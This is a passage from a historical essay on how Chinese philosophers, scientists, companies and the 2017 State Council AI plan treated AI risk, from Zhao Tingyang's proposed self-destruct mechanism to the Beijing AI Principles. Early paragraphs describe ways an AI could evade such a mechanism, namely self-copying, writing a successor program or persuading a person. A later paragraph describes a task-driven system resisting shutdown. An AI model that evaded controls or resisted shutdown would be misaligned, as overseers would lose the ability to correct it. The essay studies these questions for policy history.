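Zhao proposes building a kind of bomb into the AI system that would destroy it if it tried to change its own programming. If the bomb worked, the system could not improve itself, so it would stay roughly as capable as its makers had left it.

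Such a bomb would be hard to design, above all because people would have to make one that a system much cleverer than they are could not defeat. Machine-learning systems change their internal settings whenever they learn, so engineers would have to distinguish permitted learning from forbidden modification, and nobody has an exact test for that. A system could also leave its own program alone and write a better one for another computer, or persuade a person to do it. If the system had copied itself, the bomb would have to reach every copy. The bomb also would not protect against a system that was already dangerous when it was built.

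Zhao's political answer is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an ancient Chinese idea that he had already developed into a theory of international politics. In his version, the whole world is one political community with no outsiders. While states are rivals, each has reason to fear that the others will build superintelligence first, and so to cut corners on safety. A single world community would remove that reason because there would be no foreign rivals.

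This condition addresses a problem that the other two do not, because a self-destruct mechanism protects nobody unless every developer installs it. It is also the furthest from being met, since no such world order exists and building one could easily take longer than building the machines. A world authority strong enough to inspect every laboratory would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and other countries might suspect that an order with a Chinese name would be led by China. A treaty between the few states able to build such systems would be easier to achieve and might provide much of the benefit, although it would lack the shared loyalty that Zhao wants.

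Zhao's diagnosis also conflicts with the 2017 plan's opening appeal to international competition, because he sees rivalry between states as part of what makes superintelligence dangerous. A government that adopted his view would have had to reconsider why it was pursuing AI, a much larger change than adding a clause on safety. He returned to the subject in a 2022 book. Xuejian Zhou reviewed it for English-speaking readers in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

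### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in his 2018 essay that the emergence of strong AI would probably bring humanity's greatest crisis of survival. He concluded that serious researchers who really believed their efforts would succeed "should not touch strong AI", in Tse's translation.

Zhou's advice is the same whether strong AI is five years off or a hundred. A researcher who expects to fail has little reason to try to build it, and one who expects to succeed would be helping to cause the crisis.

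Zhou made the point again in 2022, in a discussion that the journal editor Weijie Zhao wrote up in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022). He said that computer scientists want to make intelligent tools that obey and help people. He compared them with the inventors of aircraft, who took inspiration from birds but did not need to copy how birds fly. He therefore saw no need to create self-conscious beings that might disobey humans or even replace them on the planet.

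Tan Tieniu, who had lectured to China's legislators on AI in 2018, agreed with him. Tan thought AI with all of human intelligence was "neither possible nor necessary" and should not be a major direction for research. Yet Tse's slides quote him describing the leap from narrow to general AI as the inevitable trend of the next generation. He may have meant something more modest by "general", since in 2022 he was happy for one system to handle several tasks. Readers of Chinese statements from this period have to check which meaning the speaker intends.

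Zhou's argument is weak at the same point. In 2022 he described the thing to avoid as a self-conscious organism. A system that could plan, write software and deceive people without being conscious would count as a tool by that description, even though it might have every ability that worried Bostrom. Researchers might also build strong AI unintentionally, by making ordinary tools a little more general each year. There would then be no moment at which they clearly had to stop to follow Zhou's advice.

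Advice to individual researchers also does little to restrain their competitors. If careful scientists stay out of the field, less careful ones may still build general AI. In January 2019, Tse quoted a Tencent vice president who named general AI as one of the three strategic directions of the company's AI laboratory, and the head of AI research at the retailer JD.com, who listed seven technical obstacles to building it.

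*Research on AI Risk* (Wang Yanyu, 2020) gives reasons to doubt voluntary restraint in general. Wang, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, regards strong AI as a major future risk and expects ethical limits and company self-regulation to fail. He also points to the belief that innovation should have no forbidden zones. Zhou wanted researchers to recognise one such zone, but he did not propose a way to enforce it.

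### The Chinese Room reply

Among the philosophers who denied the danger, Cai Shushan and Xue Xiaodi matter most for the history of the plan. On 15 March 2016, the day AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, the General Office of the Party's Central Committee and the Ministry of Education asked experts for advice on AI, including how to define it precisely and what to do about it. Cai, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, submitted a report. Cai and Xue expanded it into an article, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, which the *Journal of Peking University* published in 2016 and which was later translated into English.

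This is the closest documented link between a philosopher and the leadership on AI risk before the plan, and Cai used it to reassure officials. Cai and Xue write that talk of doomsday and the end of human history is "not to be taken seriously" and that nobody needs to panic about machine learning. Other experts presumably answered the same request, perhaps with different advice. There is no evidence that Cai's report changed anyone's mind, but it reached the government more than a year before the State Council completed the plan.

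Cai and Xue divide human cognition into five levels: nerves, psychology, language, thinking and culture. Animals share the lower two, and only humans have the rest. Cai and Xue find machines behind humans at every level. A person can recognise a parked bicycle from a new angle, but a computer may fail to. A Chinese speaker knows at once that one can say "eat a canteen", meaning eat in one, but not "eat a classroom". A program can write verse in the style of the Tang poet Li Bai, but not as well as he did. Cai and Xue accept that machines win at chess and Go, but compare this with cars, which outrun people without alarming anyone.

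They support this survey with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape in the rule book and passes out the characters it specifies, which form excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the conversation.

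Searle argues that a computer is in the same position as the man. It follows a program that handles symbols by their form alone, and the man can do this perfectly without knowing what any symbol means. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics have long replied that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Cai and Xue side with Searle and conclude that digital computers will never acquire human intelligence. They go further and say that no AI will outperform human intelligence in the foreseeable future.

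That last step does not follow. Searle's story assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside asked how to break into a bank's computers, and the rule book was good enough to produce a working method, the bank would lose its money whether or not anyone in the room understood the question. Worries about capability concern the room's output, and Searle's argument places no limit on that.

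Cai and Xue answer the worry about capability with their five-level comparison, since a machine that cannot recognise a bicycle is unlikely to take over the world. But their evidence concerned the machines of 2016, and much of it is now out of date. Current language models handle the canteen and classroom examples without difficulty. Searle's argument may still be correct, because it was not a forecast of performance.

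A system that someone has set to finish a task might resist shutdown because it can't finish the task once it is off. It would need a goal in its design but no feelings about it, just as a chess program protects its king without wanting to win in any human sense. This counts against one possible defense of Cai and Xue, that a machine that understands nothing also wants nothing and so has no motive to harm anyone. Fu Xiaolan, a psychologist who took part in the 2022 discussion with Zhou, said something similar, that people and animals use their intelligence to stay alive, while computers lack that desire and follow instructions.

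The argument was attractive partly because some Chinese writers held that strong AI must be conscious. By that definition, an argument against machine understanding looks like an argument against strong AI and everything people feared from it. *How Will "Strong AI" Change the World?* (People's Tribune, 2016) makes a similar argument. It classes AlphaGo as weak AI and notes that such a system might well pass for human in conversation, though this would have nothing to do with having a mind. It treats losing control of present machines as no different in kind from losing control of an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant. It takes more seriously the danger that a few people might use the technology to damage the freedom and dignity of the rest.

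Some philosophers separated the question of whether strong AI is true from the practical question of what software can do. Xu (2018), in *What if the “Chinese Room” is Updated as the “Japanese Room”?*, uses a variant of Searle's Chinese Room to examine how well language software copes with the physical situations in which people speak. Xu treats the truth of the strong AI thesis as merely a metaphysical matter with little bearing on that test.

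### Philosophers who expected to live with it

Later writers replied to the fear of superintelligence without relying on Searle. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021), Yuan argued from a Marxist position that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on how society organises production. This is persuasive about unemployment, where much depends on who owns the machines. It assumes too much as a reply to Zhao Tingyang, who feared a machine that would no longer be a tool that people use.

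In *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa acknowledges that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humans. He remains positive because people improve their own intellects as they invent and upgrade AI, and because he expects them to direct their own evolution from now on. This would protect people only if they improved about as fast as the machines, and human biology changes slowly even with help.

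The Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, asked philosophers what AI meant for Chinese thought and collected their essays in a volume published in English in 2021. One contributor argued that AI would bring the "end of humanity" only in the sense that humans would lose their claim to be special. The contributor suggested that people might combine with machines, and that Daoists would accept this more easily than most because they never thought humans so distinctive. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), Wang and Ma argued that machines could in principle be conscious and that humans could live with them in harmony. Their position is almost the reverse of Cai and Xue's, though equally hopeful.

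The disagreement continues. In November 2025, Yang Qingfeng (2025) argued in *Reflections on AI Continuity Theory* that breaks separate narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, disputing the view that each stage leads smoothly to the next. In February 2026, China Daily published an article that put safety first in developing superintelligence, one of many such warnings after 2022.

### A survey of opinion on strong AI

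The best evidence of opinion beyond a few essayists is a survey that Zeng Yi and Sun Kang carried out between 18 May and 14 July 2021 and published in 2023 as *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They collected 1,049 responses to a 13-question questionnaire, of which 1,032 were valid. They defined strong AI as AI that reaches or exceeds human level in all respects. The definition did not include consciousness, so respondents were judging something close to what Bostrom had in mind.

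About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 per cent came from other natural sciences, 5 per cent came from the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations. Zeng and Sun reported separately on 63 experts who held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

| View | All respondents | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
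| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | About 69% | 69.35% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | About 69% | 75.81% |

More than three quarters of the AI scholars and developers thought that strong AI was achievable, as did 80.65 per cent of the experts with honours. Respondents most often chose 2050 as its arrival date, followed by "after 2120", and about 11 per cent gave no date. Only about three of the experts expected AI to reach the human level by 2030, and 21 per cent of the experts thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly.

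When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned machines that people could not control. Respondents outside the AI field were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk. Support for developing strong AI was lowest among respondents in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64 per cent, but there were only about 55 people in this group.

The sample was not random. Zeng and Sun shared the questionnaire through WeChat and their own contacts, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject, and Zeng had been teaching students about existential risk for some years. The 68 per cent may also include people who were hardly worried, because "poses an existential risk" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a likely outcome. The survey came four years after the plan, so it cannot show what Chinese scientists believed in 2017.

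At least 45 per cent of the survey's respondents must have thought both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it, assuming everyone answered both questions. Their reasons for developing it included higher productivity, protection from natural disasters and the exploration of the universe. Zhou Zhihua, by contrast, had argued that anyone who believed in the danger should leave strong AI alone.

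## The policy scholars and companies who put near-term harms first

A third group of experts wanted China to develop AI quickly while writing rules for harms that people could already see, such as breaches of privacy, biased decisions and accidents. The group included lawyers, standards specialists, researchers at internet companies and a few AI scientists. They agreed with Pan Yunhe and his colleagues about speed, but thought that without rules, public resistance could hold AI back. They acknowledged superintelligence but mostly left it to future research.

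Their position is clearest in three documents: a book led by the internet company Tencent (November 2017), a white paper on technical standards (January 2018) and the Beijing AI Principles (May 2019). All three came out after the State Council completed the 2017 plan, so they could only have influenced how officials carried it out.

### Why they started with visible harms

If an app leaks its users' addresses, investigators can find out what happened, who ran the app and what the users lost. A court can order compensation, and a regulator can check whether complaints fall after a new rule. None of this was possible for superintelligence in 2018, because it had no victims or manufacturer, so even a policy scholar who found Zhao Tingyang's essay convincing might have had nothing to put in a regulation.

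The experts also argued that rules would help the industry. *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), translated by Ding, says the public must trust that the benefits of AI far outweigh the harms, and "only then is it possible to develop AI". *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) gives the example of tests for facial recognition systems and service robots, which could prevent the kind of well-publicised accident that turns people against a technology. An official with growth targets to meet therefore had a reason to want safety rules. But a danger that nobody has noticed does not reduce public trust, and a company can sometimes win trust back with reassurance alone.

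Their other argument was about China's influence abroad. A technical standard is a shared specification, such as one for how devices exchange data. If it includes a patented method, every manufacturer that follows the standard pays the patent's owner. According to a Chinese business saying that Ding and colleagues quote, first-tier companies make standards and third-tier companies make products. Chinese officials also regretted having had little say in the rules of the early internet, and wanted a "right to speak" on AI. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* says in its preface that China and the rest of the world are on roughly "the same starting line" and warns that the opportunity might not last.

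China soon gained a prominent place in this work. In October 2017 the two main international standards bodies set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its chair was Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, and a Chinese official led one of its study groups. The Americans won the secretariat, which does much of the organising. According to Ding and colleagues, the committee's parent body wanted it to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias as well as engineering. This let China put forward its views on AI ethics, though other countries did not have to accept them.

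### Tencent's book and the "controlling spell"

The Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy think tank, produced the book with Tencent's AI laboratory, Tencent's platform for outside developers, and the internet law centre of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The publisher's page for the English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the law centre as an adviser to government departments on legislation and policy, so some of the book's authors already had a way to reach officials.

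The chapter most relevant to advanced AI is Tencent Research Institute's *23 "Strong Regulations" for AI* (2021). The Chinese term, *jungui*, literally means military regulations, but the translator explains that the authors meant strict rules for AI development in general. They also wanted "controlling spells" for AI, a phrase from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk restrains the Monkey King with a spell that tightens a band around his head. The monk needs the Monkey King's strength for the journey, and the authors likewise wanted AI to be both powerful and firmly controlled.

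The Tencent authors begin with the computer pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should feel humbled by intelligent machines even if they could still switch the machines off. They report that leading academics worry about machines more intelligent than humans. Unlike Pan, they say one purpose of regulation is to prevent human extinction by keeping AI safe and controllable. They attribute the fear to others, so it is less clear how far they shared it.

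Ding reports that the chapter discusses the Asilomar AI Principles in detail. Researchers and entrepreneurs drew up these principles at a conference in California in January 2017. The 23 principles, the same number as in the chapter's title, cover near-term matters such as privacy as well as catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Of the more than 150 people who attended the conference, only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution.

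Another chapter urges China to go from follower to leader in AI legislation and in responding to the problems AI causes. It thus presents AI ethics both as protection for humanity and as a field in which China could gain standing. The two aims can support each other, but they conflict if the safest rule is one that another country has already written.

CAICT launched the book at a seminar in November 2017, which representatives of the Supreme People's Court attended. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said that people should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively. Li Guobin, head of a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose.

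### The white paper on standards

The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, compiled the white paper, and the national standards agency oversaw it. Of the thirty organisations that contributed, twenty-one were companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The rest were mostly universities and research institutes. Ding and colleagues point out that none were civil society groups of the kind that lead similar discussions in the United States.

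The drafters adopted part of the engineers' thinking. They repeat Pan's account of how the field's goal had changed and cite a speech he gave in June 2017. They go beyond him on safety, writing that an AI system keeps making decisions after someone starts it and that its designers may be unable to predict the results. They add that nuclear technology needs large facilities, whereas a skilled person can build AI anywhere and its spread is hard to track. This comparison no longer fits the most capable systems well, because developers now train them in enormous data centres.

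The drafters doubted that traditional controls would work, so they wanted developers to give AI design goals that match the interests and morals of most people. The system should then make fairly safe decisions even in situations its designers had not foreseen. The drafters clearly identified what researchers now call the alignment problem, the task of giving AI the right goals, but did not suggest how to solve it.

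Most of their other proposals deal with harms that were already familiar:

- **Liability.** The law should set out the duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, so that it is clear who is at fault when something goes wrong.
- **Transparency.** People should know how and why a system reached a decision. A university that trains a program on past admissions might otherwise repeat old discrimination against women without realising it.
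- **Trade secrets.** Companies should keep records and accept reasonable review of their products, but they may keep the core parameters of their systems secret.
- **Privacy.** AI can work out things that people never agreed to disclose, including facts about their friends and relatives. The law should therefore regulate how companies use data, as well as whether they have consent to collect it.

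Although a state agency oversaw the document, the drafters also warned that government departments and their staff might misuse personal data.

An earlier section of the white paper's full Chinese text discusses advanced AI. It classes every existing system as weak AI and includes consciousness in its definition of strong AI. It says strong AI had made little progress and cites American experts who thought it unlikely for at least several decades. It also describes a mainstream view that nobody can build strong AI before people understand how human intelligence works. According to the white paper, most brain scientists expected that to take centuries or longer, if it was possible at all.

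The white paper then describes a faster route. Engineers would map the structure of a brain, build a device that copies it and train the device until it behaved intelligently. The drafters thought this might be possible within decades, because it needs difficult engineering but no theory of the mind. Huang Tiejun had been similarly hopeful about building a "superbrain", and his university contributed to the white paper. But the paper lists only organisations as contributors, so the passage's author is unknown.

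In 2018, the drafters were confident that conventional computers could never produce strong AI. They therefore had little reason to write standards for it, and the section on safety has no separate provision for it. Today's systems, whether or not they are conscious, have acquired a very wide range of abilities on digital chips without copying a brain.

### Zeng Yi and the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who later surveyed opinion on strong AI, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the other bodies that took part: Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league whose members included Baidu,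 Alibaba and Tencent.

Although the principles were not a central government document, the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing academy, and TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) says the ministry very likely approved the text. Zeng also had some official standing. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* lists him as a member of the committee that issued the government's own principles that June.

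Seven of the fifteen Beijing principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Most concern near-term harms. Developers should reduce bias and make their systems easier to explain and audit. Users should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. On jobs, Zeng and his colleagues were more cautious than the vice minister Li Meng had been at the briefing on the 2017 plan. They urged caution in promoting AI applications that might have "huge impacts on human employment". They also called for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". But they shared the third view, that rules should keep pace with the technology and not hinder its proper use.

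The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, general AI and superintelligence. It also recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature in the future".

Zeng and his colleagues asked for research that was missing from Pan's five directions, but their request was modest. They did not mention extinction or loss of control here and, unlike Zhou Zhihua, did not ask anyone to stop or delay work on general AI. They did not say who should pay for the research or what should happen if researchers found a serious danger. They also put the principle under governance, although developers would be the first to see many of the risks.

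The principle also shows that people with different priorities could accept the same text. A company worried about privacy complaints gave up nothing by endorsing research on superintelligence, and someone worried about superintelligence had no reason to oppose better data protection. Some of the near-term principles might help with both problems. Zeng and his colleagues asked developers to make AI systems more robust and controllable, which matters for a delivery robot and would matter more for a system that could outwit its operators. The two groups would have disagreed over how to divide a budget or whether to release a risky system, but the principles did not require them to decide either question.

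*Artificial Intelligence and China*, a January 2020 reading list for researchers by Ding, Fischer and colleagues, called the principles arguably the most significant Chinese document on AI ethics up to then.

### Whether unenforced principles matter

TechNode called the Beijing principles "yet another list of feel-good sentiments", a complaint it also made about Western ones. It quoted Chris Byrd, a researcher at Oxford, who said the world had enough AI principles and needed to get into the details. The Beijing principles didn't require any company to change a product, and no regulator could punish a company for ignoring them.

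Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, raise the same problem for AI ethics around the world. They ask whether courts could enforce such statements and whether engineers could build them into working systems. They also suggest why statements of principles ask for so little. Ethicists who work closely with developers can influence them, but only by keeping their advice narrow and practical. More radical demands usually come from people further away and have hardly any effect. If this is right, near-term rules were a more promising start, since a developer could easily have agreed with a sentence on superintelligence and then forgotten it.

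The criticism applies less to the white paper. Ding and colleagues explain that standards in China work somewhat like regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even when they are not formally binding. The drafters listed 23 standards they considered urgent for China. A principle of transparency can become a pass-or-fail test for products if someone writes the test and officials require it.

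The Beijing principles had some defenders too. TechNode itself thought they had more substance than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published a few days earlier, which it found bland. It gave Zeng and his colleagues credit for acknowledging the risks of general AI and superintelligence at all. Zeng's group had also asked for more detailed guidelines for each field in which people use AI. Wu, Huang and Gong, in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, report that Chinese governments, research bodies and companies had started projects on technology for governing AI. Such tools could help developers who wanted to follow the principles, but would not force others to use them.

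### Whether ethics served the companies' image

Companies had an interest in appearing responsible. Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute, summed up Tencent's principles as "ARCC", pronounced like "ark". According to the institute, he said that AI needed an "ethical ark", as human civilisation had needed Noah's. TechNode considered a speech Si gave in 2018 the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles in China, but thought it lacked the detail to persuade a sceptic.

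The companies' business gave sceptics stronger grounds for doubt. In May 2019, the same month the industry league endorsed the Beijing principles, Alibaba brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. TechNode also cites a 2018 paper by researchers with Chinese state funding on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity, and links such work to mass surveillance of some ethnic groups. Zeng and his colleagues wrote that AI should respect privacy, dignity and freedom, but did not directly address state surveillance. The white paper warns about officials misusing data, but its preface welcomes AI's ability to detect changes in the public's "collective consciousness and psychology". Of the 20 Chinese standards then moving towards international adoption, 19 were for biometrics, which identifies people by their bodies.

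The concern seems to have been partly sincere. TechNode believed that the Beijing principles were probably written in good faith. It also noted that Tencent and Baidu had made most of their statements on ethics in Chinese for a domestic audience, so they were not mainly trying to impress foreigners. A publicity department would have cut the white paper's admissions that engineers tend to ignore ethical issues and that the industry protects trade secrets at the expense of transparency.

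A rule can be good even if companies support it for mixed motives. A company that supports safety tests to protect its reputation still has to pass them. The greater problem is that companies' motives affect which rules they will support. They had good reason to accept rules about accidents and bias, because those problems put customers off, but much less reason to accept limits on surveillance contracts or on how capable their systems could become. They could also easily endorse research on the risks of superintelligence, because it would not delay their products.

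## What the 2017 plan says about safety, ethics and long-term risk

The 2017 plan covered most of the harms that policy scholars and companies would soon write about, including lost jobs, breaches of privacy and unsafe products. It set deadlines for ethical norms, laws and safety assessment. It did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, the dangers that Zhao Tingyang and Zhou Zhihua described a year later, although one obscure phrase about robots may hint at something similar.

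The plan's main statement on risk is a paragraph in its opening analysis, after paragraphs on what AI can do for China's international position, economy and public services. In it, the State Council calls AI a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, shake law and social ethics, infringe personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It expects far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. The council says China should develop AI "vigorously" while taking the risks very seriously, minimizing them and ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

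The standard English translation, by DigiChina, differs slightly from this list. Its translators wrote "social theories" where the Chinese has "social ethics", probably because *lunli* (ethics) and *lilun* (theory) look and sound alike. They made the same mistake near the end of the plan, where they turned the "ethical" challenges of AI into "theoretical" ones, and they left out a phrase in the guiding principles about meeting risks and challenges with foresight. A separate translation by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, a think tank, gets all three passages right. The Chinese text uses *lunli* 15 times, so the plan emphasizes ethics a little more than the DigiChina version suggests.

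### Deadlines for norms, laws and safety assessment

The State Council wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some fields of AI to be in place by 2020. By 2025 it wanted the beginnings of a full system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess the safety of AI and control it. By 2030 that system should be "more complete".

Ethical norms are quicker to write than laws, and companies can ignore them without facing legal action. The timetable therefore gave the industry several years to grow before a general body of AI law would apply to it.

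The plan lists safety assessment only among its aims for 2025. To meet that aim, the government would need tests, people able to run them and the power to act on the results. The State Council set no further safety aim for 2030, by which time it wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence.

The 2017 plan treats rules as one of the conditions for growth. In its aims for 2020, ethical norms are listed under a better "development environment", together with new applications and skilled staff. In its aims for 2030, they share an entry with training centres. The plan sets industrial targets in yuan but gives officials no way to tell when a legal system has been "initially" established.

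### Laws and ethics

One chapter of the plan sets out six "guarantee measures", policies meant to support the rest of the plan. Two of them deal mainly with risk. One of these covers laws, regulations and ethical norms that, according to its heading, should "promote the development" of AI, and much of its content serves that purpose. For example, the drafters chose self-driving cars and service robots for early safety rules because companies were already fairly close to using them. The rules were meant to provide a legal basis for adopting the new technology quickly.

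The measure also calls for research on civil and criminal liability when AI causes harm, on protecting privacy and property, and for a system to trace what went wrong and hold someone accountable. Officials were to determine the "legal subject" in AI and its rights and duties. This could mean deciding which company or person is responsible for a system, or whether a system could have legal standing of its own. DigiChina's translation, "clarify the main body of AI", omits the legal meaning.

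On ethics, the 2017 plan calls for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, an ethical framework for cooperation between humans and machines, and a "multi-level" structure for moral judgement, which it does not explain. It also calls for assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits, and for ways to handle emergencies when AI is working in complex settings. The clause on emergencies could cover an incident with a driverless bus in a crowd or something far more serious.

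### Supervision and testing

The plan's longest passage on risk is the measure on safety supervision and evaluation, which begins with national security. Under this measure, officials should study how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, build a system of protection that combines people, technology, equipment and management, and set up a mechanism for monitoring and early warning. They should also forecast and track the development of AI.

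The plan then describes a two-level regulatory system, in which designers would be accountable for how they build AI and regulators would supervise how people use it. For example, if a self-driving taxi hit a pedestrian because its software could not recognise people at night, the fault would lie in the design. The fault would lie in the use if the operator sent the taxi out at night even though its software worked only in daylight. Supervision would cover the whole process, from the algorithm to the finished product and its application.

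The 2017 plan also called for companies to regulate themselves, and for heavier penalties for misusing data, infringing privacy or breaching ethics. It did not say what the penalties should be or which ministry should impose them.

The most technical part of the measure calls for methods and indicators to test AI's complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and potential economic impact. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a result. For a program that finds tumours on scans, a test might check whether doctors can tell what in the image led to a diagnosis. The plan also calls for a testing platform for use across different fields. It asks officials to "promote" safety certification for products, but does not ban the sale of uncertified systems.

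Some of this reappears in the plan's research programme. The State Council asked for machine-learning methods that are highly interpretable, methods that protect privacy, and a platform with models and tools for testing the safety of algorithms. These tasks were probably more likely to get funding than the general appeals to prevent risk, because scientists could apply to do them. People could also support them without being worried about the future. Pan Yunhe, for example, had wanted AI to be more explainable because he thought current systems were technically poor.

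### What changes when *anquan* means "safety"

In August 2017 a reader of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, posted a link to the analysis by Creemers and colleagues. Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a long-standing interest in the subject, replied with his own translation of the supervision measure. He mainly objected that DigiChina's translators had written "security" throughout the passage, without asking whether *anquan* meant security or safety in each case.

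*Anquan* occurs eight times in the measure, including the heading. DigiChina translates it with a form of "security" every time. Wei Dai kept "security" for national security and for two mentions of cybersecurity, and changed the other five. The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds new technology, faced the same choice when it translated the plan into Japanese, which has both *anzen*, written with the same characters as *anquan*, and *sekyuriti*, borrowed from English.

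| Subject | DigiChina | Wei Dai | NEDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system in the heading | "security supervision" | "safety supervision" | *anzen* |
| System of protection | "security protection" | "safety and security protection" | *sekyuriti* |
| Early warning | "security monitoring" | "safety monitoring" | *sekyuriti* |
| Limits on AI development | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" | *anzen* |
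| Certification of products | "security certification" | "safety certification" | *anzen* |

The measure seems to be mostly about protecting secrets and networks in DigiChina's version, while in Wei Dai's it looks like the outline of a safety regulator, with early warnings, tests and certificates.

Wei Dai is clearly right about certification. The plan mentions it after a list of tests for qualities such as uncertainty and interpretability, which concern whether a product works as people expect. His case is weaker for early warning, which the drafters put in the same sentence as national security and state secrets. NEDO's Japanese translators used *sekyuriti* there, but this evidence is only suggestive because they also used *anzen* for national security.

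"Safety" can mislead English readers too. On a forum like LessWrong, "AI safety" often meant keeping very advanced AI under human control. Elsewhere, the plan uses *anquan* for food, nuclear power stations and public order. A Chinese official reading the word in this measure would have had no particular reason to think of superintelligence.

### Jobs in the near term, social ethics in the long term

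The supervision measure includes the plan's only explicit ranking of AI risks by time. Under the measure, officials should concentrate on employment in the short term and on social ethics in the long term, according to Wei Dai's translation.

One of the plan's measures deals with employment. The State Council wanted research on which jobs AI would change, a system of lifelong training, and help for people in simple, repetitive work. It also promised to help people who had already lost their jobs because of AI find new work. DigiChina's translators left this group out. The drafters therefore expected some unemployment, although Vice Minister Li Meng was reassuring about jobs at the launch.

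The plan neither defines social ethics nor sets out a comparable programme for it. The term presumably covers how AI might affect family life, trust and people's duties to one another. If so, parts of the plan work against social ethics. The State Council asked developers for "emotional companionship" assistants for old people and for digital assistants that could respond to their users' feelings. Zhao Tingyang later worried that such machines would make people less willing to tolerate one another.

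A search of the Chinese text confirms that this idea of the long term is narrow. The words for loss of control (*shikong*), extinction (*miejue*) and the singularity (*qidian*) do not occur. The characters for "superintelligence" appear once, but only as part of a phrase about very powerful computing facilities. The characters for "strong AI" appear only where a verb meaning "strengthen" comes before "AI". General AI appears once, in a list of research topics, where the State Council asks for mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI.

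The plan also called for "superhuman perception" and for hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. It aimed for breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that could learn on its own. It attached no special precautions to any of these aims. This may be because Pan pictured people and machines working together, so a person would still be part of the system.

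The omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance. In the summer of 2017, the Chinese journal Science & Technology Review discussed whether AI would threaten humanity and described opinion as divided between two extremes. Its main example was a 26 June article by the investor Kai-Fu Lee in the *New York Times*. Lee thought the greatest threats were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. The plan's list of harms is much closer to Lee's concerns than to Stephen Hawking's, but Lee's article is very unlikely to have influenced the plan, because the State Council completed it only 12 days after the article came out.

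People close to the planning were willing to discuss superintelligence in a book. In *Reconstructing Our Orders* (Jin, 2018), 92 contributors, mostly from Shanghai University, examine AI's effects on society. Xu Kuangdi, who had helped persuade China's leaders to adopt an AI programme, wrote the foreword, and the acknowledgements thank Pan Yunhe and Li Meng. The chapter on safety warns that "super intelligence" may gain consciousness and the ability to improve itself, which could endanger human leadership of the world and even human survival. The book suggests that the subject was not taboo in planning circles, but it is not evidence of what the drafters thought while writing the plan, because the contributors finished it in December 2017, after five months of work.

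### "Robot alienation"

The measure on laws and ethics ends with international cooperation. The State Council wanted China to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to do more research on shared international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision", in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese for "robot alienation" is *jiqiren yihua*. *Jiqiren* means "robot", *yi* means "different" or "abnormal", and *hua* means "to transform", so a very literal translation would be "robots becoming other". The phrase occurs once in the plan, without explanation.

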